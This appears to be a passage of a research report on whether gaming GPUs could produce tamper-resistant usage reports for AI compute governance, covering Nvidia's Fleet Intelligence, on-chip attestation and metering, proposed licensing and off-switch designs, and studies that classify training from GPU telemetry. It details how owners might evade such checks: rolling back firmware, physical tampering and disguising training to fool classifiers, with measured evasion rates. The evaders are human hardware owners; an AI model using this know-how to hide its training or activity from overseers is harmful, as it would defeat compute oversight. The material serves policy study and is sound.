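In data centres that take part, Fleet Intelligence sends GPU data to Nvidia's servers, which keep a history even when a restart resets the machine's counters. But the operator still controls the host. Installing the agent requires administrator rights, and Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide gives a one-line command for removing it. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects, but the Apache 2.0 licence also lets them modify it (Nvidia, 2026).

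These limits matter a great deal for enforcement, but less for Nvidia's intended purpose, because an operator has no reason to deceive its own dashboard. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that the service can show where each GPU is operating, which might discourage smuggling, but doubts it would be an effective control while operators can decline to join. Nvidia has since decided to require some customers to use the service, which weakens that objection for them. The location evidence is also fairly weak, because the server details on Nvidia's list include an internet address but no timed replies, which are harder to fake.

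### What gaming and workstation cards support

Some of this software runs on gaming cards. Nvidia's *Getting Started* guide to an earlier version of DCGM lists limited support for GeForce and Quadro cards from the Maxwell generation (2014) onwards. Quadro was Nvidia's name for its workstation cards, which it sells for professional work such as engineering design. The current feature list shows the same functions for GeForce and Quadro.

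| Function | GeForce | Workstation cards | Data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVML readings | Limited | Limited | Full range |
| DCGM readings, health checks and job statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DCGM automatic notifications | No | No | Yes |
| DCGM diagnostic tests | Level 1 only | Level 1 only | All levels |
| Fleet Intelligence readings | Not listed | Not listed | Ampere generation and newer |
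| Fleet Intelligence attestation | Not listed | Not listed | Blackwell and Vera Rubin |

An enthusiast with a Linux PC could use DCGM to record the energy and memory use of a fine-tuning job on a GeForce card. The results would stay on that PC, and its owner could edit them.

Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, supported data-centre GPUs from three generations at its general release: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Version 1.4 added some data-centre GPUs from the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, including the A100, L40 and L40S, which the service had previously rejected as "unqualified". An earlier update was meant to stop the agent from enrolling machines with the wrong GPUs.

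The RTX 4090 is absent from the list because of its product line, not the age of its design. The L40 is on the list and belongs to the same generation, Ada Lovelace, so Nvidia can evidently collect these readings from chips of that generation. A gaming PC would also fail to meet the agent's software requirements, which are Linux and Nvidia's data-centre driver.

According to one release note, Fleet Intelligence now suppresses an irrelevant alert for unspecified "RTX cards". Nvidia also sells RTX-branded cards for servers, so the note is poor evidence that the service works on a GeForce or an ordinary workstation card.

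The more important difference is attestation, which proves a card's identity and firmware using keys and certificates in the hardware. Letting GeForce cards into Fleet Intelligence might take little more than a change to the list of accepted products, but that would only add readings that the owner can falsify. Nvidia supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its two newest data-centre generations. That excludes the H100, although the H100 can produce attestations in its separate confidential-computing mode.

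### Why consumer cards lack usage tracking

Nvidia has not publicly explained why it left usage tracking out of GeForce cards, so any account of its reasons is partly inference, though some of the circumstances are well documented.

The clearest reason GPU makers don't track usage is that no rule requires it. Neither the EU's training threshold nor the US export rules require a card to record or report its work. A company that added tracking anyway would bear the cost and face complaints without meeting any legal obligation.

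Nvidia's documents also show that it uses monitoring and security features to separate its product lines. It limits Fleet Intelligence, fast data transfer between machines and the H100's protected processing area to the data-centre line. Nvidia may do this for commercial reasons, since any feature that gaming cards lack gives large customers a reason to pay for data-centre chips. Or it may have built the tools for the customers who wanted them and seen no point in testing them on anything else.

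Nvidia's concern for its reputation is partly documented. When it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, it said that its GPUs do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It did not limit that statement to data-centre products, so building compulsory tracking into GeForce cards would contradict it. Jacobs interprets the lack of any way to disable GPUs remotely as an attempt to prevent fears about backdoors. It is plausible that the same fears have influenced the design of gaming cards, but this is an inference.

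We infer gamers' lack of demand for a service like Fleet Intelligence from how differently they use their cards. Lambda, a cloud company that tried Fleet Intelligence early, praised its alerts about failing hardware and its reports on the whole fleet. A person with one graphics card has no fleet to track and can notice trouble from a loud fan or a stuttering game. Gamers do like to watch temperatures and load, but free local tools already show them, and gamers would gain nothing from having the same numbers sent to a regulator.

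Privacy law probably discourages tracking as well. A record linking a card's serial number to a home internet address and the hours it was in use would reveal a good deal about a household. In the European Union, such a record would generally count as personal data, which a company needs a legal basis to collect. Data-centre readings usually describe a business's servers, so they raise fewer privacy problems. No public document shows that Nvidia or AMD considered tracking and rejected it on privacy grounds.

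Offline use is the weakest of the usual explanations for why consumer GPUs don't track usage. A graphics card works without an internet connection once its driver is installed, so its maker could not count on receiving reports from every machine, but the card could store its record and send it later. Fleet Intelligence's agent already has an offline mode that writes readings to local files. The difficulty is protecting the record from the owner until it is sent, which is just as hard on a PC that is always connected.

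A GPU maker with another reason to count AI work could do so even if gamers were indifferent. In 2021 Nvidia limited the cryptocurrency-mining speed of new gaming cards because miners were buying cards that it wanted gamers to have, though few buyers would have asked for the limit. Nvidia has no comparable commercial motive to count AI work on gaming cards, and it now advertises AI as a reason to buy them.

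## What would a trustworthy usage report from a chip require?

If a law required gaming cards to report their AI work, Nvidia would have to make the reports hard for owners to falsify, even though owners control everything else in the PC. That takes several parts, and an owner who defeats any one of them can send false figures or none. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe most of these parts in detail in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They had data-centre chips in mind and suggest that governments could exempt gaming GPUs, but a gaming card would need the same parts.

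### A key and approved firmware

Whoever receives the report (the verifier) has to know which chip it came from. The chip can show this by adding a digital signature, which it makes with a private key, a secret number stored on the chip. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to produce one. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate both keys itself, so that no copy of the private key exists elsewhere, and that a registry list the public keys.

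The chip needs a unique key to sign its reports, because otherwise anyone could forge one on an ordinary PC. The owner must also be unable to copy the key out of the chip, or a program could use it to sign reports that the card was idle while it was actually training a model. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 when it is made, according to Ansari. Nvidia lists no attestation service for GeForce cards, so even if those chips contain suitable keys, outsiders cannot check a signature from one.

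Many gaming PCs have a Trusted Platform Module that could sign reports in the card's place. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests something similar for AI accelerators that lack the right hardware, provided they stay permanently joined to a processor that has it. But a gaming card's owner can move it to another PC in minutes. The module would also sign whatever numbers the owner's software gave it.

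The chip therefore has to control the firmware that supplies the numbers. When the card starts, a small program fixed in the chip checks that Nvidia signed the firmware and blocks it if not. This program and the private key are called the chip's root of trust, because every later proof depends on them. Without the check, an owner could install firmware that reported zero operations every week, and the chip would sign each report. The H100 makes this check, and gaming cards have had something similar. Shavit cites Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a rule enforced by signed firmware.

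The mining limit also shows why a signature is not enough. In 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on the RTX 3060, and people who had saved a copy still had it after the company withdrew it. If an update added a meter to today's gaming cards, owners could reinstall the earlier firmware, which Nvidia also signed. To prevent this, the chip needs anti-rollback protection, a record of the lowest version number it will accept, which can go up but never down. An owner might also delay the update until just before an inspection, so Shavit suggests that chips may have to prove in advance that they have installed it.

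### Counting the work

O'Gara and colleagues list several things the meter could count: uses of the floating-point and integer circuits, data moved to memory, data exchanged with other chips, traffic through the PCIe slot, energy and clock cycles. Memory traffic reflects the movement of weights and training examples, while energy and clock cycles show only how hard the chip was working. Clock cycles are a good choice for a single measure because they are easy to count and hard to falsify. Using several measures would let the verifier notice when one figure does not fit the others.

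The choice matters because a chip can attest only to what it meters. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, says of compute budgets that a chip can attest to FLOP, tokens or running time, but not to "abstract compute". The chip can show how much computing a model used, but not whether the result was harmful.

Chips already count much of this. Ansari reports that the H100 has performance counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Gaming cards also have performance counters, which profilers read. Users can reset these counters, however. O'Gara and colleagues call for "secure meters" that users cannot change and that reset only on permitted occasions, such as licence renewal.

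The total also has to survive a restart, so the chip could store it in a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Such a counter is awkward to build for a count that changes quickly, because flash memory, which holds data without power, is slow to write and wears out with constant rewriting. The chip could instead keep the running total in fast memory and copy it to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor storing enough energy to make a last copy when the power fails. Without the capacitor, each power cut would erase up to an hour of work from the record. For counts that rarely change, such as the number of licences used, the chip could burn one microscopic fuse for each step, which is very hard to undo.

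### Getting the report to a verifier

An owner could try to hide a week of heavy use by resending a genuine report from a quieter week. To prevent this, the verifier begins each exchange with a challenge, a random number it has not used before, and the chip includes the challenge in what it signs. The verifier can then reject an old report because it contains the wrong challenge. A trustworthy clock on the card also helps, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes one among its requirements for rules that depend on time.

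Once the chip has signed the report, the driver, Windows and the home router can all carry it without being trusted, because changing a single digit would make the signature invalid. But any of them could still block the report.

A reporting system therefore needs a rule for cards that stop reporting. If nothing happens to them, the people with the most to hide will block their reports. In one version of Shavit's design, the chip sends its record to a server and stops working until the server confirms receipt. Milder rules might give the owner a few months' grace, then slow the card down or require an inspection. But a rule that slows or stops the card restricts its use as well as measuring it, and would penalize honest owners whose internet connection had failed.

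### Protection against the person holding the card

Anyone who owns a card can open it. Without physical protection, they could extract the private key or interfere with the meter, and the chip's reports would still look genuine. O'Gara and colleagues call a chip tamper-resistant if attacking it costs more than some attackers can afford, and tamper-evident if an inspector could quickly and cheaply see that someone had attacked it. A tamper-respondent chip reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could defeat.

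The H100's protections are weak against an owner who wants to deceive someone else, because Nvidia designed them to protect cloud customers. Shavit assumes that a determined owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's signatures and firmware checks, and so relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards.

The amount of protection needed depends on the opponent. Ansari argues that for companies and criminal groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A government could defeat stronger protection, so the aim there is to make sure that tampering leaves evidence. Physical attacks also have to be repeated on each chip, which even a state would find impractical for thousands of chips. A flaw secretly built in at the factory would be more serious because it would affect every chip in a production run.

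The table shows how much of the chain exists.

| Part | H100 | GeForce cards |
|---|---|---|
| Key that outsiders can check | Yes | No attestation service |
| Check for signed firmware | Yes | Yes, at least for the mining limit |
| Block on old firmware without a meter | No metering firmware exists yet | No metering firmware exists yet |
| Meter | Performance counters, which users can reset | Performance counters, which users can reset |
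| Permanent tally of AI work | No | No |
| Signed answer to a challenge | For identity and firmware only | No service for this |
| Channel to a verifier | Optional, through Nvidia's services | No |
| Rule for silence | No | No |
| Protection from the owner | Weak | None designed for this purpose |

### A weekly report from one RTX 4090

A complete report could be very small. The table below shows a possible format, with made-up readings for an RTX 4090 whose owner ran the 27-hour fine-tuning job described earlier and played some games. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes.

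| Field | Bytes | Last report | This report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card identifier | 16 | 7F3A… | 7F3A… |
| Firmware fingerprint | 32 | C219… | C219… |
| Verifier's challenge | 16 | 04BE… | E86D… |
| Report number | 8 | 83 | 84 |
| Time on the card's clock | 8 | 1 March, 20:00 | 8 March, 20:00 |
| Tensor-core operations | 8 | 61.2 × 10^18 | 66.0 × 10^18 |
| Other arithmetic operations | 8 | 90.4 × 10^18 | 91.6 × 10^18 |
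| Data moved to and from memory | 8 | 1,900 PB | 1,963 PB |
| Data moved through the PCIe slot | 8 | 410 TB | 413 TB |
| Time switched on | 8 | 3,100 hours | 3,140 hours |
| Fault and tamper warnings | 8 | None | None |
| Signature | 64 | 91D0… | 3B77… |

This comes to 192 bytes a week, or about 10 kilobytes a year. A week of reports from 100 million cards would total 19 GB, which would fit in the memory of a single RTX 4090. *Technical Options* recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, and these are longer. One standard type takes 2,420 bytes, which would bring the report to about 2.5 kilobytes, still too little data to be an obstacle.

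The totals cover the card's whole life, so losing one report does little harm. The next report includes the missing week's work, and the verifier can see from the report numbers that one is missing.

If the signature is valid, the challenge matches and the firmware is an approved version, the verifier can conclude that this chip performed 4.8 × 10^18 tensor-core operations since the last report. The card was on for 40 hours, so it averaged 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second, about a fifth of its training peak. The verifier can also rule out that the card did a large training run alone. At its training peak, an RTX 4090 performs at most about 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a 10^25 FLOP training run would need at least 100,000 such cards for a week.

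The verifier cannot conclude from a report of tensor core use that the card trained a model, since some games use tensor cores too. The report also doesn't show who was using the card, where it was, or whether other cards were working on the same job. O'Gara and colleagues warn that people could hide the total size of a job by dividing it between sites. To calculate the total, a verifier would need to know which chips had worked together. Any conclusion drawn from the report also depends on nobody having defeated the card's physical protection without triggering a warning.

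### Four ways to build it

Researchers have proposed several designs that use these parts, all for data-centre chips. They differ mainly in what evidence leaves the chip and what happens if the owner does not cooperate.

**Snapshots of the model.** Shavit wants chips to record evidence of training. At random moments, the firmware would briefly pause the chip and copy the model weights from its memory to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if any weight changed, and either keep the hash on the chip or sign it and send it to a server. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when a snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

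The owner also has to keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. A verifier who finds a hash on a chip asks for the matching weights and transcript. The two sides then check, on computers they both trust, whether the training described would have produced those weights. This could show much more than a count of operations, such as whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, but it also demands much more of the owner. Shavit acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out a secure and efficient way to check transcripts.

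Because Shavit does not rely on remote signatures alone, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The number they need to inspect each month is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q),

where p is the desired chance of catching a forbidden training run. The share of all chips that took part in the run and saved a snapshot of it that month is q. Suppose there are 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, each saving a snapshot every ten days on average. To have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's within a month of its end, inspectors would need to check about 24,300 chips a year. For a run 400 times larger they would need only 60, because it would involve far more of the chips.

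CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would let the chip run only if it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The chip's maker or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. Each licence could name one chip and carry a higher number than the last, so that owners couldn't share licences or reuse old ones. A regulator could make renewal depend on receiving a usage report, so a chip that sent no reports would eventually stop working.

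Intel already sells something similar through Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences that unlock extra functions in their chips. CNAS suggests first using firmware updates to add an early version of the licence to exported AI chips, then making chips tamper-evident so that occasional inspections would catch cheating. Fully tamper-proof chips would come later.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called flexHEG, in which a second, openly documented "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a protective enclosure surrounds both. The guarantee processor can inspect everything that enters or leaves the chip, so it could count FLOP and apply rules that governments agree on later. A set number of authorised parties would have to sign each firmware update, so no government could change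 the rules alone. The processor might require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Owners could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together.

The flexHEG design could produce a usage report, but it rules out sending information without the owner's permission, and the owner would be able to review the report first. In the 2024 version, trying to open the enclosure erased the chip's secrets and permanently disabled it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes disabling the chip optional. This would matter a great deal for a gaming card, because a card that had lost only its key could still run games, though it could no longer sign a valid report. Petrie and colleagues describe an effort to build a prototype from ordinary parts for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, but they do not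 intend it to meet all their security requirements.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into the chip, each controlling some essential part of it. Each block keeps an allowance of operations, which is zero when the chip is switched on. To add to it, the block issues a random challenge and must receive a licence signed for that challenge. Each authorised operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it runs out, the block stops its part of the chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip around them. The main version stores no secret on the chip, because the blocks only check signatures.

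That also means the blocks do not sign reports. Whoever issues the licences knows the maximum work the chip could have done, but not how much it actually did. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that so few transistors would leave room for defences against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage.

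Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. The table below gives Ansari's ratings for the mechanisms closest to each of the four designs.

| Design | Evidence that leaves the chip | If the owner does not cooperate | Ansari's rating |
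|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Hashes of the model's weights | Inspectors investigate; in one version the chip stops | Requires R&D |
| Licensing module | Signed statements about firmware and use | The licence expires | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D against determined attackers |
| flexHEG | Whatever claims the agreed rules call for | The processor blocks the chip | Requires R&D |
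| Security blocks | Requests for licences | The blocks stop the chip | Requires R&D |

Ansari gives the same "requires R&D" rating to on-chip metering, which every usage report depends on. Adapting existing performance counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but the result would also be the easiest to defeat. Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic rules and cooperative companies, and something like flexHEG for agreements between rival states. These are one author's judgements from published work, and chipmakers may have made progress they have not announced. The mechanisms that Ansari rates as deployable now, including cloud records, power monitoring, inspections and export controls, don't depend on proof from the chip, but few of them would help with a GPU in someone's home.

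### Why gaming cards are harder

In a data centre, monitoring does not have to rely on a chip's own security alone. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system for international agreements in which inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and outside measurements of power and network traffic would back up the mechanisms on the chip. If these still left doubt, someone could cut the power to the whole building. Four of the eight proposals they compare include verification on the chip, and those four also include on-site inspectors. Nobody would accept inspectors and cameras in ordinary homes, so a gaming card would have to be secure without them.

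Shavit's formula can be used to estimate how many inspections would be needed. About 23,400 RTX 4090s running at their full training peak could perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. If they were scattered among 100 million gaming cards and saved snapshots at the same rate as before, inspectors would need to check about 10,400 cards a month, or 126,000 a year, for a 90% chance of finding one of them. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 126 inspectors, and 126,000 households would have to hand over a card. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would need to check about 12.6 million cards a year. Shavit deliberately excludes consumer devices and describes policing personal computers in this way as highly unacceptable on ethical grounds.

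Home PCs are also switched off often and sometimes have no internet connection. Petrie's security blocks suit servers that run for months, but their allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off. A gaming PC shut down every night would need new licences every evening before it could show a game. Petrie suggests licences that last for days in case the network fails, but that would not help after a restart. Petrie's estimates also assume 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block each day, so 100 million cards would need 2.3 million signed licences a second.

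A three-month reporting deadline, as in flexHEG, would suit home GPUs better, but missed reports would still produce many false leads. If 99% of 100 million cards reported on time, a million would not. Most of those would be broken, unplugged or waiting to be sold, and no one could investigate them all.

Resale makes the register of owners unreliable. The private key stays with the card for life, so a verifier would still see the correct total of operations, but might question someone who sold the card two years earlier.

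A tamper-respondent enclosure could react to ordinary repairs and upgrades as if they were attacks. Owners open their cards to replace dried-out thermal paste or fit water cooling, and repair shops replace faulty memory chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that components could check one another's identity and not work in unfamiliar combinations, partly in response to the workshops that rebuild gaming cards for AI. This might stop those workshops, but it would also stop independent repairers unless the maker gave them a way to approve new parts. Sensors could also give false alarms. If there were 100 million cards and one false alarm per 100,000 cards a year, 1,000 innocent owners would lose a key or a working card every year.

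Software attacks can be repeated faster than physical ones. If someone published a single flaw in the metering firmware, millions of owners could send false reports until Nvidia fixed it and they installed the update. O'Gara and colleagues are somewhat reassured that accelerators stay in use for only around three years, because each new generation can fix the last one's flaws, but many gaming cards stay in use for longer.

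The extra parts would also raise the price of cheap cards by a larger percentage. If secure memory, a capacitor and extra testing added $20 to each card, that would be less than 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator but almost 7% of the price of a $300 gaming card. Cheaper cards also have smaller chips, so the 10,000 security blocks that take up 0.5% of an H100 would use about 2% of the 18.9 billion transistors in an RTX 4060. Nvidia could use fewer blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer to defeat. A sealed enclosure would be even harder to add, because it would have to protect the chip and its memory while letting out up to 450 watts of heat.

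None of these designs would help with the cards people already own. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* offers an approach that does not need new hardware. A verifier sends the GPU puzzles that take a predictable time to solve, and a GPU that is busy with something else answers late. Other puzzles require certain data to stay in the card's memory, so the answers slow down if another program has pushed the data out. The paper found clear differences in timing, but left exact thresholds for each type of hardware to future work. The method shows whether a GPU is busy at the moment of the test and does not keep a lifetime total of use. The owner of a home PC could also refuse to run the puzzles, so the method would need a rule for GPUs that don't respond.

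## Could a usage report tell AI training from a game?

The example weekly report could not show whether a model or a game had used the RTX 4090's tensor cores. That requires workload classification, or inferring from measurements what kind of job a processor is running. In laboratory tests published in 2026, classifiers labelled 97% to 98% of recordings correctly, but none of the studies lists a game among its test programs. With 100 million cards in use, even a very low error rate would also produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

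### How the signals differ

Each training step has three phases: a forward pass through the network, a backward pass that works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and an optimiser update that changes the weights. Inference uses only forward passes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. An owner can spread this energy use over a longer time but cannot avoid it.

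*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes the optimiser update as the most recognisable phase of training. The card's power dips briefly at each update, which doesn't happen during inference. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would leave the arithmetic circuits partly idle and explain the dip.

The table shows typical patterns. The entries for games are general expectations rather than measurements from these studies.

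| Job | Matrix units | Memory traffic | Power | Duration | Traffic with other cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Short bursts if AI features are on | Varies with the scene | Follows the action and the frame rate | Minutes to hours | Almost none |
| 3D rendering | Bursts, if AI removes noise from the picture | Varies with the scene | High, with pauses between frames | Minutes to days | Little |
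| Cryptocurrency mining | Almost none | Heavy for some currencies | Nearly constant | Days to months | Almost none |
| Inference | Heavy | Very heavy while generating text | Rises with each request | Seconds per request | Little, if the model fits on one card |
| Training | Heavy | Heavy, especially during updates | Repeating cycle | Hours to months | Regular exchanges, if cards share the job |

Heavy use of the matrix units (Nvidia's tensor cores) is a good sign of AI work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* cites analyses showing that matrix multiplication makes up more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. But this is true of both training and inference, so tensor-core use does little to distinguish them.

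Comparing arithmetic with memory traffic can sometimes distinguish training a model from running one. Memory speed limits text generation, but arithmetic speed limits prompt processing, much as it limits training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 ways of running models on an H100 without training them, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. A classifier therefore needs to use changes in the readings over time as well as their averages.

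Traffic between cards can help identify training when several cards share a job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that cards training a model together have to share their corrections to it, while separate batches of inference need no close links. It also warns that advances in distributed training may make this sign useless. In the INTELLECT-1 run, about 38 minutes passed between exchanges, and someone watching the network during that time could easily have seen nothing. A card that trains a model alone sends no corrections.

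### What three studies found

Rahman and Tajdari's June 2026 study is the only one of the three that tested consumer cards. It covered an RTX 4050 in a laptop, an RTX 5080 in a desktop PC and RTX 5090s in the cloud, along with six data-centre GPU models. Rahman and Tajdari logged nine NVML readings once a second, including utilisation, memory use, power, temperature and PCIe traffic. The dataset covers 1,404 runs, or about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including 36 of mining and 36 of rendering or video processing.

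The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. It labelled each 30-second stretch of readings as training or not training, using 166 features such as average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. It was correct for 98.2% of stretches. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of inference, mining, rendering and idle cards combined.

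Results on the consumer cards were also good. When Rahman and Tajdari trained and tested a classifier on one card model at a time, accuracy was 95.1% for the RTX 4050, 97.6% for the RTX 5090 and 99.9% for the RTX 5080. A classifier trained only on the other eight GPU models made no mistakes on any of the three. This is encouraging for new cards but less so for new games, because the training data probably included many of the same programs running on other GPUs.

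They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The 20 families of disguise mostly slowed the training, changed its timing, or mixed it with other work. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught every case. On disguises it had not seen, its average accuracy was 92.2%. It did worst when the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier, catching between 43% and 87% of those cases. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, because traffic between the GPUs gave it more data to use. Most home PCs have only one GPU, so training on them is harder to detect.

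All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Ensuring that would require protected counters and signed reports, which gaming cards lack. Rahman and Tajdari compared the RTX 5080's power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall, and the two rose and fell closely together for ordinary jobs. Some disguises made the PC's main processor work so hard that the plug showed 180 to 230 watts more than the card reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work. However, the owner would control a plug in their own home.

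In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp classified workloads without using data from the host computer. They clamped a current probe around the cables supplying one H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. The non-AI workloads were mostly short test programs for jobs such as sorting numbers or copying memory. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Accuracy was still almost 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

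Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 recordings of disguised training. When tested on a type of disguise it had not seen before, the classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four types. The fourth was a light form of fine-tuning hidden among ordinary inference, and the classifier caught 48% to 88% of those cases, depending on the model. An extra rule that looked for the power dip during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule to cause no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. Disguising the training also slowed it by 28% to 69% in the four models for which they give figures. An owner cannot forge the readings from an inspector's probe, but an inspector would have to install a probe in every PC.

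*Timing and Memory Telemetry*, from February 2026, describes a method that doesn't require trusting the host or the GPU. It measured how long two data-centre GPUs, a T4 and an H100, took to solve puzzles, sometimes while they were also running a language model. In 550 tests on the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the required data had moved out of the GPU's own memory. That delay is easy to detect, but it shows only that something else needed the memory, which could be a game with large textures. The test data filled 60 GB of the H100's 80 GB, and the same share of an RTX 4090's memory would leave 6 GB for a game.

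The paper includes no attempt to separate training from inference, and it leaves false-positive and false-negative rates to future work. One of its puzzles mainly uses the GPU's tensor cores, and another mainly uses the ordinary cores. Comparing the puzzles' delays might give a rough idea of the workload, but nobody has tested this with a game.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | *Timing and Memory Telemetry* | Gargiulo and Kulp |
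|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Nine models | T4 and H100 | One H200 |
| Consumer cards | Three models | None | None |
| Trusts the host computer? | Yes, or needs protected counters | No | No |
| Games among the listed tests | None | None | None |
| Accuracy | 98.2%, training or not | Does not classify workloads | 97%, three classes |
| False positives | 3.06% | Not measured | Included in the 3% of labels that were wrong |
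| Disguises new to the classifier | 92.2% on average; 43–87% for the hardest | Not tested | At least 99% for three types; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with the extra rule |

### When the game itself uses AI

Many recent games are harder to tell from AI training because they use AI to draw the picture. With upscaling, the card draws each frame at a low resolution and a neural network fills in the detail. With frame generation, the card creates extra frames between those it draws normally. Nvidia's version of these features, DLSS, runs neural networks on the same tensor cores that train language models. AMD and Intel have similar features.

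AI upscaling is inference, so a classifier that labelled a game that uses it "AI" would be technically correct. The label would be useless to a regulator, because it would apply to millions of people playing games. Some games also run small language models to write dialogue for their characters. One of Nvidia's lighting techniques trains itself, so even "training" can be a correct label for part of a game.

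Upscaling could give a gamer the same lifetime total of tensor-core operations as someone who had fine-tuned a model, but weekly totals would distinguish the two. As a rough calculation, suppose a game runs at 120 frames a second and the upscaler keeps the tensor cores busy for one millisecond per frame, or 12% of the time. If they ran at the same speed as in the 27-hour fine-tuning job, the game would need 225 hours to perform as many operations. Someone who played for 20 hours a week would reach that total in about 11 weeks.

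Timing could also help tell training from a game. An upscaler runs once per frame, dozens or hundreds of times a second, whereas a training step often takes around a second. Readings taken once a second, like those in Rahman and Tajdari's study, average the frames together and hide this difference, but a faster counter inside the card could record it. A report could also include whether the graphics circuits were active, which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence records for data-centre GPUs. A card with busy tensor cores and idle graphics circuits is probably not running a game, though an owner could keep the graphics circuits active by leaving a game open while training a model.

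Nvidia has already used a kind of workload classification on gaming cards. Its 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining worked by recognising the algorithm used to mine Ethereum. AI training is harder to recognise because it has no single algorithm and games now use some of the same arithmetic.

### False alarms among 100 million cards

Accuracy in a laboratory says little about how many alarms would be right in practice, because the laboratory datasets contain a great deal of training. Among home PCs, hidden training clusters would be extremely rare. Suppose there are N cards, of which n belong to hidden clusters. If the classifier catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

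n × d / (n × d + (N − n) × f).

If 1,000 of 100 million cards were in hidden clusters, a test that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise 990 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms would be right. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the test would raise 989 true alarms and about 3 million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 3,100 would be right.

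At Shavit's rate of 1,000 inspections per inspector per year, following up 100,000 false alarms would take 100 inspectors a year. If the check ran every week and produced as many new false alarms each time, the follow-up would take about 5,200 inspectors, and nearly all of their visits would be to innocent people.

The 0.1% false-alarm rate also has to apply to a card's whole week. A card used for 20 hours a week is in use for 2,400 stretches of 30 seconds. If each stretch had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, 91% of owners with that much use would be flagged at least once in a given week. A usable system would need to combine many stretches into one judgement.

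For half the alarms in the example to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001% per card. Even if a classifier made no mistakes in testing, testers would have to run it on about 300,000 innocent cards to be 95% confident that its true rate was no higher than that. By the same reasoning, Gargiulo and Kulp's 250 non-AI recordings could not rule out a false-positive rate of 1.2% for that kind of work.

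A larger share of alarms would be right if more cards were in hidden clusters. With 100,000 such cards, about half the alarms would be right even at a 0.1% false-positive rate. That number of cards is also more realistic for a serious training run, because at the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 RTX 4090s would need more than six years to perform 10^25 FLOP, even if they could share the work perfectly.

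Even a correct detection of AI training might not matter to a regulator. Fine-tuning a model at home is a normal hobby and falls far below any training threshold. If one owner in a thousand did it, a perfect classifier would flag 100,000 people for something they were allowed to do. To tell these hobbyists from a hidden cluster, the regulator would need evidence of how much computing the cards did and whether they worked together.
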